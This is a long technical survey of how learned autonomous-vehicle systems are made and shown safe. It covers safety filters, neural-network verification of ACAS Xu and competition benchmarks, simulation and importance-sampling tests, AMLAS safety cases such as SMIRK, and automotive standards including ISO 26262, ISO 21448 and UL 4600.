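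A fallback that always stops the car also interferes with its task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) found that when a predictive filter's only emergency manoeuvre was to halt, the learned policy often got stuck in front of obstacles it could have driven around. They added a planner that searches a few steps ahead for a better manoeuvre. They also penalised the policy whenever it triggered the filter, so that it learned to avoid doing so. On 13 simulated tasks, their filter intervened 76% less often than the halting version, and the policies earned 29% more reward.

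The planner may choose only routes that allow the car to make an emergency stop at every step, so stopping is always available as a last resort. This design is sensible where a stationary vehicle is safe. On a motorway, the last resort would have to be something else, such as reaching the hard shoulder. The filter would then have to check at every moment that the car could still get there, though some motorways have no hard shoulder for several kilometres.

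## Mathematical proof and simulated testing before release

Before a policy, filter or fallback goes on the road, its developer can look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. A mathematical proof can show that a network never gives a particular output for any input in a set, including inputs nobody thought of trying. But this requires a property written as a formula and a fairly small network. Simulated driving can include the whole car, but it only samples what might happen, and its models of traffic and physics can be wrong.

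### Bounds on a tiny network

A proof about a trained network $f$ usually has this form:

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

$X$ might be all situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead, and $Y$ all outputs that command a turn. A verifier calculates limits on the output over the whole of $X$ at once, because $X$ contains far too many inputs to try one by one. If the limits lie inside $Y$, the property holds. If they don't, the verifier tightens them or searches for a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ with an output outside $Y$.

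Suppose a tiny network reads a car's distance $x$ from the centre of its lane, in metres and negative to the left, and outputs the strength $y$ of the steering correction:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. The engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 while the car is within a metre of the centre.

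The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $a$ and $b$ are each between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because $a$ and $b$ can't both be large, but the intervals don't record that both depend on the same $x$.

A better method keeps $x$ in the formulas. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\max(0,x)$ never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

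$$a \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad b \le \frac{1-x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y \le 1$$

The $x$ terms cancel, which proves the property.

In larger networks the bounds from these lines are usually somewhat loose. The verifier can then split the problem, in this example into $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$, and both ReLUs become exact straight lines in each half. But every ReLU that could go either way may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Practical tools therefore use the bounds to settle as many ReLUs as they can and split on the rest.

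### Networks that steer aircraft apart

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of over 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side.

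Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked these networks with a new verifier based on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets the ReLU equations fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. These are some of the results:

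| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
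| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation was a real mistake in which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A failed proof can also mean that the requirement was badly chosen. Another property, which failed on 35 of 36 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks violated it because they tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable.

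Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can be extremely slow in the worst case. They used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They checked regularly that the rounding errors stayed small but did not claim that this guaranteed the proofs were correct.

### Correct advice can still end in a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft moves in between. Proving that a collision is impossible therefore requires a closed-loop analysis. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted one under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

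The researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks had a finite number of possible inputs. They then started from every possible near-collision, meaning a horizontal gap under 500 feet at the same altitude, and worked backwards second by second to see whether any normal flight could lead there. Within about a minute they found paths that did. When they replayed these paths with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

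In one case, the system's own aircraft was slow, and the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but this was already too late. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran proved the version with rounding safe for every intruder speed up to about 1,300 km/h, provided the system's own aircraft flew at about 1,100 km/h or more, which is faster than an airliner cruises. They found another collision when it flew just below that speed. They also proved the version safe for one fixed pair of speeds, about 220 km/h for the system's own aircraft and 200 km/h for the intruder. These networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't mean the lookup table is unsafe. But it shows that dozens of networks can pass a sensible test, such as never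 answering "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead, and still fail to prevent collisions.

One way around the difficulty is to analyse the aircraft before the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. An earlier proof had established which advice keeps two aircraft apart for an unlimited time, so the verifier only has to check that the network never gives any other advice. This check resembles a safety filter's, but it happens once, before release, and covers every situation.

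### What verifiers could do by 2026

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one.

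The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. Its results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu properties | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Learned safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
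| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within a limit of about two minutes per instance. One of them, PyRAT, took at most 2.1 seconds on each of the first 28. Some of the original runs took days or never finished, so the problem is close to solved for networks of this size.

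The safety certificates matter for the filters in the previous section because some filters use a trained network to mark the boundary of the safe region. The tools checked such networks over the whole range of situations in control tasks with two to six variables, and half the certificates were wrong in at least one situation.

The image results look like a big advance in scale, because the National Academies had named the same 138-million-parameter design as an example of a network that was hard to verify. The properties are modest, though. Some allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow small changes to all of them. The object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to very large general-purpose networks, called foundation models, so a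 large end-to-end driving model is probably infeasible to verify too.

The road-sign networks use weights restricted to plus or minus one to save computing power. For most of the test images, the winning tool found a small change that altered the network's answer. No tool proved the networks robust on any of the images.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but doing so makes the networks less accurate. One competition network, trained this way on small photographs in ten classes, got 84% of unaltered images right. The winning tool could guarantee a correct answer for 66% even if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

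Verifiers can have bugs. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the competition's winner. These proofs may be correct, but the rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the instances where counterexamples were easy to find. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

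This would be particularly useful for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main instances and gave no wrong answers, while the winner solved 3,164 and gave one wrong answer.

### Why nobody can prove "there is a pedestrian here"

The ACAS Xu networks take five physical quantities as input, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. A camera image has a million or more pixel values, and nobody can define a pedestrian in those terms, which is why pedestrian detectors are learned.

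Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take one photograph $x_0$ that a person has labelled "pedestrian", and let $X$ be all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$X = \{x : |x_j - x_{0,j}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j\}$$

The property is that the network answers "pedestrian" for all of them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces this kind of property to the discovery that changes too small to see can make even a very accurate network give a wrong answer.

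Robustness is useful, particularly against deliberate attacks, but proving it is little evidence of how the system will behave in ordinary driving. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 step out of 255, the set contains only images that look identical to the original. If the pedestrian moves a pace to the left, many pixels along the edge of the body change by far more than $\varepsilon$. Proofs for 10,000 photographs would therefore cover almost none of the images the car takes. The National Academies make a similar point about changes in the weather, which often can't be described as simple pixel changes.

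One proposal is to train a second network to generate realistic variations and then verify both networks together. One benchmark in a verification competition roughly follows this approach. A generator draws a picture of a car at a stated distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the stated distance for every setting in a small range. Of 21 such properties, the winner proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12.

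With five inputs, this is as manageable as ACAS Xu, and the property concerns something a driver would care about. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, at 64 by 64 pixels or fewer, so it doesn't cover cars in spray if the generator never produces them.

### Scenario catalogues and coverage

Since nobody can prove that perception works, developers test it, mostly in simulation. They usually organise the tests by scenario, at increasing levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario gives the range of each quantity, for example a gap of 5 to 50 m. A concrete scenario fixes every value so a simulator can run it.

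If six quantities describe a cut-in and engineers try ten values of each, there are a million concrete scenarios. About 120 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, which catches any failure that depends on only two quantities. Those runs could easily miss a failure that needs a particular combination of three, such as a short gap, a wet road and a low sun, because they cover at most 12% of the thousand combinations of those three quantities.

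The scenarios may also be incomplete. Many catalogues start from records of human crashes, which the US Department of Transportation sorted into 37 types in 2007. These records are a good guide to what goes wrong on roads, but automated cars can fail in ways that people don't, such as mistaking a woman pushing a bicycle for a succession of new objects.

Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much a catalogue of encounters is missing. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 40 types that appear only once, the chance is about 0.4%, and a fleet with 1,000 encounters a day would at first meet about four new types daily. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types, and the recordings have to come from the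 places where the cars will drive.

### Counting a one-in-a-million event

A catalogue shows whether the car passes each test, but not how often it will crash. To estimate that, the simulator has to produce situations about as often as they occur in real traffic. Let $p$ be the chance of a crash in one simulated run. After $N$ runs, the natural estimate is the number of crashes divided by $N$. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of $p$, is

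$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

The expected number of crashes is $Np$, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If $p$ is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At one minute each, the runs add up to 190 years of driving, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new version of the software.

In their aircraft study, Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft approaching the same altitude, and found about one near-collision in every 21 million. The aircraft using the system never flew faster than 376 km/h in those near-collisions, but by working backwards, Bak and Tran had found a case in which it flew at 1,058 km/h.

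Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each crash counts with a weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{probability of run } i \text{ in real traffic}}{\text{probability of run } i \text{ in the altered traffic}}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car crashes only when a lorry ahead brakes hard and a cyclist pulls out at the same time. Each happens in one run in 1,000, independently, so the crash has a probability of one in a million. The engineers raise each to one run in ten. The crash now happens in one run in 100, and its weight is $(0.001/0.1)^2$, or 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 runs they expect 100 crashes, and the estimate is

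$$\frac{100 \times 0.0001}{10{,}000} = \text{one in a million}$$

It has the same 10% error as the estimate from 100 million ordinary runs.

The saving in runs is largest when all crashes have about the same weight. If the standard deviation of the weights is three times their average, the engineers need ten times as many runs as they would with equal weights.

A more serious problem arises if the altered traffic makes some other kind of crash rarer. Suppose a second kind of crash also has a real probability of one in a million, but a probability of only one in 100 million in the altered traffic. In 10,000 runs, the engineers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. They will almost certainly report a crash rate of one in a million, with a small estimated error, when the true rate is twice that. The formula is still correct on average, but only because the rare sets of runs that include the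 second kind of crash give a huge overestimate. The method therefore works well for crashes that the engineers already know how to make more common in simulation.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

On a real street, many vehicles make many decisions, and nobody can work out by hand which decisions to make more common in simulation. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan used reinforcement learning to choose them in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They took the normal frequency of each manoeuvre from recorded human driving, then trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to choose when to do something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. Because they knew how often human drivers do the same thing, they could calculate the weights.

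Most moments in traffic are harmless and would have filled the training data with useless examples. The researchers removed them and joined the critical moments together, which explains the word "dense" in the title. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic, so the 100 million runs above would fall to between 1,000 and 100,000. The researchers also drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban one while a computer added simulated vehicles around it.

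The speed-up is convincing, but the weights are only as accurate as the model of normal driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as they do in the recordings, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be about half the true one. The Michigan group also worked on this problem in a *Nature Communications* paper of the same year, training simulated drivers to reproduce both everyday driving and the rate and types of real crashes.

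They have since combined the approach with a catalogue of scenarios in a two-part test. A car first has to handle the set scenarios, then drives in simulated traffic to produce a crash rate. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A rate that high is fairly easy to measure, since 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would give a 10% error. Acceleration is really needed for a system as safe as a human driver, which would have to cover about 1,000 times that distance for the same precision.

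### Whether to believe the simulator

More runs reduce the random error but don't correct mistakes in the simulator. The car in the earlier braking example needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s. If the simulator gives the tyres 10% too much grip, the simulated car stops in about 17 m. With an obstacle 18 m away, it stops in time in every simulated run, but the real car hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h.

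Engineers usually check a simulator by running the same scenario in it and on a test track, then comparing the results. They can also check the parts separately, for example by comparing simulated braking with measured braking, or a detector's errors on simulated images with its errors on photographs. These comparisons are easiest for ordinary driving. Violent crashes and very rare events are a main reason for using a simulator, but there is little or no real-world data to compare them with.

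Even perfect agreement between the simulator and track tests is limited evidence. If 100 paired tests all agree, the $3/n$ rule implies only that the simulator is probably wrong in fewer than 3% of such scenarios. That is too weak to show a crash rate of one in a million, because errors in 3% of runs could hide tens of thousands of crashes per million. Engineers have to supplement these tests with physical arguments, such as why a braking model that is accurate at 50 km/h should also be accurate at 60 km/h.

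There was no internationally agreed way to judge such evidence until November 2026, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments used for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it works at three levels: how the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Use matters because a simulator that is accurate for motorway driving in dry weather may be unsuitable for estimating how often a car fails to detect pedestrians at night.

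The scheme can support evidence for approval under a new UN regulation but does not replace the regulation's requirements. It gives developers and authorities a common method, which should make it harder to present a weak simulator as a good one, but it cannot supply the missing data on rare events.

### When the simulator is itself a trained network

A growing number of simulators are world models, networks trained on recorded driving to generate what the car's sensors would detect next. Baidu's Apollo World is one, and the British developer Wayve has built several. World models have an advantage for testing perception because they can produce more realistic camera images than hand-built graphics, and developers don't have to write rules for details such as how a cyclist wobbles.

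A world model is also learned from data and may be wrong where the data are sparse, which is the problem that testing was supposed to solve. If the recordings contain few floods, it may generate a convincing video of a car driving safely through deep water. An engineer can look up and correct the value for tyre grip in a conventional simulator, but a world model has no such number to inspect.

A driving policy and a world model trained on recordings from the same fleet may also share blind spots. If people on crutches rarely appeared in those recordings, the simulation used to train and test the policy would rarely include them either. This resembles the case of several sensors that all fail in the same spray, and testing with data from a different source is a similar remedy.

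Importance sampling also becomes harder, because the weights require the probability of each event in real traffic. A model that represents traffic as a set of decisions can provide this probability, but a video generator usually can't do so reliably. One compromise is to use a conventional traffic model to determine where each road user moves, and the world model only to draw the scene.

The new ISO scheme may not fully cover such simulators yet. Wayve's policy lead, Daniel Quirke, welcomed the scheme but told Highways News he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods. Until it does, developers will have to make their own case for trusting a world model, and they should start by showing how the model behaves in situations absent from its training data.

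### What each method would have missed

A proof covers only what its formula includes, and for a driving policy the formula usually omits the sensors, the rest of the software and the behaviour of other people. Testing misses cases between the tests, scenarios absent from the catalogue and errors in the simulator itself. The crashes described earlier illustrate these gaps in different ways.

Simulation could probably have exposed the fault in Uber's software before the death in Tempe. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is an obvious scenario to test, but the test would have had to include the real perception software, because that software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. A simulator that gave the planner the correct label would have hidden much of the problem.

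In the Cruise accident in San Francisco, another vehicle threw a woman under the car. A rule of staying put after any unexplained impact would have covered this case without anyone foreseeing the details. A catalogue of scenarios would have helped less, since few people would have thought to include this one. An engineer can write such a rule as a formula because the force of an impact is a single number from an accelerometer.

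Proving that a large learned planner obeys a safety rule may be impractical, because the planner has many inputs. It is much easier to put the rule in a few lines of code outside the network and verify those.

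## Safety cases and the technical standards behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A car developer may have proved a braking rule, measured a detector's miss rate and simulated millions of miles of traffic, but still has to explain why these results make the car safe enough to release. The nuclear industry and air-traffic control relied on safety cases well before carmakers did.

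### The parts of a safety case

| Part | Invented example for a car with a learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path |
| Argument | It will do so if the detector finds them early enough and the brakes respond, so each of these becomes a smaller claim |
| Evidence | Miss rates on new images, braking distances from a test track |
| Assumption | The car drives only in daylight |
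| Counter-evidence | On the track, the detector twice missed a person in reflective clothing |

Engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

The argument linking evidence to claims in a safety case is easy to neglect. A miss rate of 0.2% on test images supports a claim about performance on a particular street only if the images resemble that street and the misses don't all involve the same person. Each condition is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

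Counter-evidence, also called a defeater, is anything that suggests a claim is false or an argument doesn't hold. The developer can respond by fixing the detector and testing it again, keeping the car out of the conditions where the problem occurs, or weakening the claim. If the developer leaves counter-evidence out, the safety case looks stronger even though the car is no safer.

### Scoping a case for a pedestrian detector

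The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a template argument that the developer fills in.

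Their own example is a stop-sign detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector and publishes the whole case, along with the software and 185 GB of images. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A run-time monitor then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if both checks succeed.

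The scoping stage defines what the component does, where it will operate and which hazards it can cause. SMIRK's operational design domain covers only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this narrow domain, the safety case needed 34 separate documents and data sets.

A workshop identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The rest of the safety case assumes that this list is complete.

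### From hazards to numbers

The second stage turns the hazards into requirements that engineers can test. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting with the number of signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs on the route gives a tolerable miss rate per sign, which can be converted to a rate per image using the camera's frame rate. This method connects the requirement to the harm, but it requires data on how many signs careful drivers miss.

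SMIRK's main accuracy threshold has a weaker basis. The system must detect pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in their own tests, which can show that 93% is achievable but not that it is safe. Within 50 m, SMIRK may miss up to 7% of pedestrians, which is in effect the same limit, so the requirement is no stricter for a pedestrian 20 m away than for one at 75 m.

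A developer who wanted harm-weighted training would begin by requiring a lower miss rate for people within the car's stopping distance. Without that requirement, a detector that missed more of these people but performed better on average would still pass.

### Data and training as evidence

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and divides them into three sets. Developers train candidate networks on the first set and test them on the second. They may not use the third set, the verification data, until they consider the network ready for release.

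The simulator offered eight human figures. Borg and colleagues trained SMIRK on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. They kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. This made the verification demanding, because the training data included no one dressed like the worker or as small as the child. If the developers had selected extra images by how much a detection would change the outcome, as in the aircraft study described earlier, they would have justified the selection at this stage.

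For the training stage, the developers log their choices and the reasons for them. SMIRK's network used its standard loss, which does not weight errors by harm. Developers using a harm-weighted loss would also log the weights and the crash model used to set them.

Such a log supports only the claim that the developers trained the network sensibly. To show that the weights worked, they would need to compare the miss rates for critical pedestrians with and without the weights, on enough pedestrians to rule out chance. Lyssenko and colleagues found an improvement of four or five pedestrians, which would be weak support. If the weights caused extra false alarms or distorted the network's confidence figures, the developers would include that in the case as counter-evidence.

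### What the verification figures show

An engineering firm that had not developed the network led the verification. These are the results, for the network alone and with the run-time monitor:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
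| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, so the case depends on the monitor. The monitor compresses the part of the image that shows the object and then tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests an object unlike those in training. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data, but it also rejected people, and misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927.

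Nearly all the extra misses involved one figure, the construction worker. He was the only man in the verification data, and misses of men rose by 2,546. The three figures appear in almost equal numbers of images, so he must have gone undetected in 8% to 9% of his images within 50 m, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but not for him. The monitor flagged anything unlike the training data, as its designers intended, but the design wrongly treated unfamiliar objects as harmless. SMIRK also permanently ignores any object the monitor has rejected once, so a brief error can leave a person unprotected.

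The last row of the table has a different problem, which is that the verification used a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The verification allowed 3%. SMIRK with its monitor failed in 2.3% of sequences, which is too many to meet the requirement, but the verification report concludes that SMIRK met every requirement.

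The complete system did better in tests. In 25 simulated scenarios the car began braking for the pedestrian as soon as it should have, and it did so again when the engineers slightly varied the speeds and distances. By the $3/n$ rule, 50 successes out of 50 still allow a failure rate of about 6%. Two of the original 25 scenarios ended in a collision because the pedestrian started too close, one at almost the car's full speed of 16 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement covers only when the car starts braking, not whether it avoids a collision.

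This stage can also include mathematical proofs. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues propose proving how much simulated fog can be added to each verification image before the network gets it wrong. A fog limit is more meaningful than a limit on pixel changes, but the safety case must then include an argument that the fog model resembles real fog.

### After the detector is in the car

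In the deployment stage, engineers check whether the earlier evidence still holds in the finished product. For example, a car's computer may store the network's parameters less precisely than the machine that trained the network, so the engineers have to repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

Developers also have to plan for problems they did not foresee. AMLAS requires monitoring while the system runs, a fallback if performance drops, and periodic checks on whether the original hazard analysis is still right. In a clinical trial of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, staff discovered that the system could correctly find cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had listed.

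SMIRK's developers kept a log of known errors. With the monitor on, the system missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The monitor was also unreliable for objects less than 10 m away, so the developers turned it off at that range.

AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues leave extending it to reinforcement learning for later work, although researchers have already applied it to a system that used reinforcement learning to recommend doses for sepsis patients. A learned driving policy would therefore need a partly new argument. AMLAS also does not cover the safety case for the whole vehicle, which is where the policy's safety filter and fallback belong. Paterson and colleagues add that nobody has settled how to define precise safety metrics for learned components or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

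### Malfunctions and integrity levels

The technical standards specify what developers have to cover in a safety case. All the standards below are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3 (where 1 means nearly every driver could handle the hazard). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

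If both of SMIRK's hazards have the highest severity and exposure, their levels depend only on controllability. A missed pedestrian scores 1 because the driver can still brake, so the total is 8 and the hazard is level B. Nobody can stop the car from braking when no pedestrian is there, so that hazard scores 3 and is level D. The standard therefore requires more protection against false alarms than against missed pedestrians, which is reasonable in a car with an attentive driver. In a robotaxi, both hazards are level D because there is no driver to brake.

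Of the standards in this section, only ISO 26262 sets numerical limits on failure, and they apply to hardware. At level D, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard recommends methods, such as tests that exercise every branch of the code. Those tests reveal little about a neural network, because processing one photograph can execute almost all of its code, and what the network has learned is in its parameters.

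The standard's larger gap is that it does not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian even though every part works as built. ISO states in its summary that the standard does not address a system's nominal performance, meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. Comments on a second working draft closed in March 2026, according to ISO. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the certification company UL Solutions, predicted publication in 2027. That looks early, because a text at this stage normally goes through two more rounds of drafts. The Chinese version, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), adds that the new edition will adapt the software requirements to machine learning and include guidance on training data.

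### When the system works as built

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, because a function isn't good enough or its specification left something out. SMIRK's failure to recognise the construction worker is an example. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse but includes misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

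Developers following the standard classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They fix or restrict the function to address known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones. They may release the system when they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough, but the standard doesn't define how low that is. An estimate such as Good–Turing can help with the unknown scenarios, within the limits described earlier.

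The standard has an annex on the implications of machine learning, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists among the main texts on the subject. The standard's current edition dates from 2022, and ISO began studying a working draft of the next one in July 2026.

### Standards for the learned part

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first of these road-vehicle documents devoted to AI. A committee can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or faults in the hardware that runs the AI. It describes properties that a developer can use to build a safety claim, but ISO (2024) says that it does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. It therefore gives a developer a structure for the argument, but does not specify how many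 training images to use or how heavily to weight a missed pedestrian.

ISO is turning the specification into a full series. In March 2026 it abandoned a plan for a second part, and on 7 October it registered two new projects, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements for any kind of AI. ISO says later parts will cover particular methods, including machine learning. Detailed rules for learned components are therefore probably years away. A report on applying the existing specification to automotive examples has been in preparation since June.

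ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI in safety systems across all industries. It distinguishes three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as SMIRK's detector
- a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, such as a hand-written filter around a learned policy
- AI as a tool for designing or developing a safety function

The distinction is useful because engineers can rely mostly on established methods for the second use. But the document is a technical report, so, as the testing company Nemko notes, it can provide information but not set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The first contains requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN. The other two contain guidance and examples. Comments on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

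ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system and has an annex on AI. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the existing risk-management standard for medical devices to machine learning, but the guidance excludes generative AI.

### UL 4600 and the complete case

UL 4600, a US standard whose main author was Philip Koopman, covers the safety case itself. It lists a very large number of topics that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must either address or give a reason for leaving out. These include technical topics, such as gaps in the training data, and topics that are easy to forget, such as maintenance or how passengers behave when there is no driver. The third edition appeared in 2023.

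The standard requires an independent assessor to judge whether the safety case's argument is complete and well supported, but it doesn't specify how safe the vehicle must be. As a result, it doesn't become obsolete whenever developers change their methods. However, a company can satisfy it with a thorough argument for a safety target that outsiders would consider too low.

### What companies publish

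Uber's self-driving unit published a safety-case framework in 2019, the year after the death in Tempe. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, later bought the unit and published its own framework in 2021. Both frameworks start from the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, and divide it under the same five headings: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

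*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach, which sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the way the service operates. The company reassesses its safety case as its software and service areas change.

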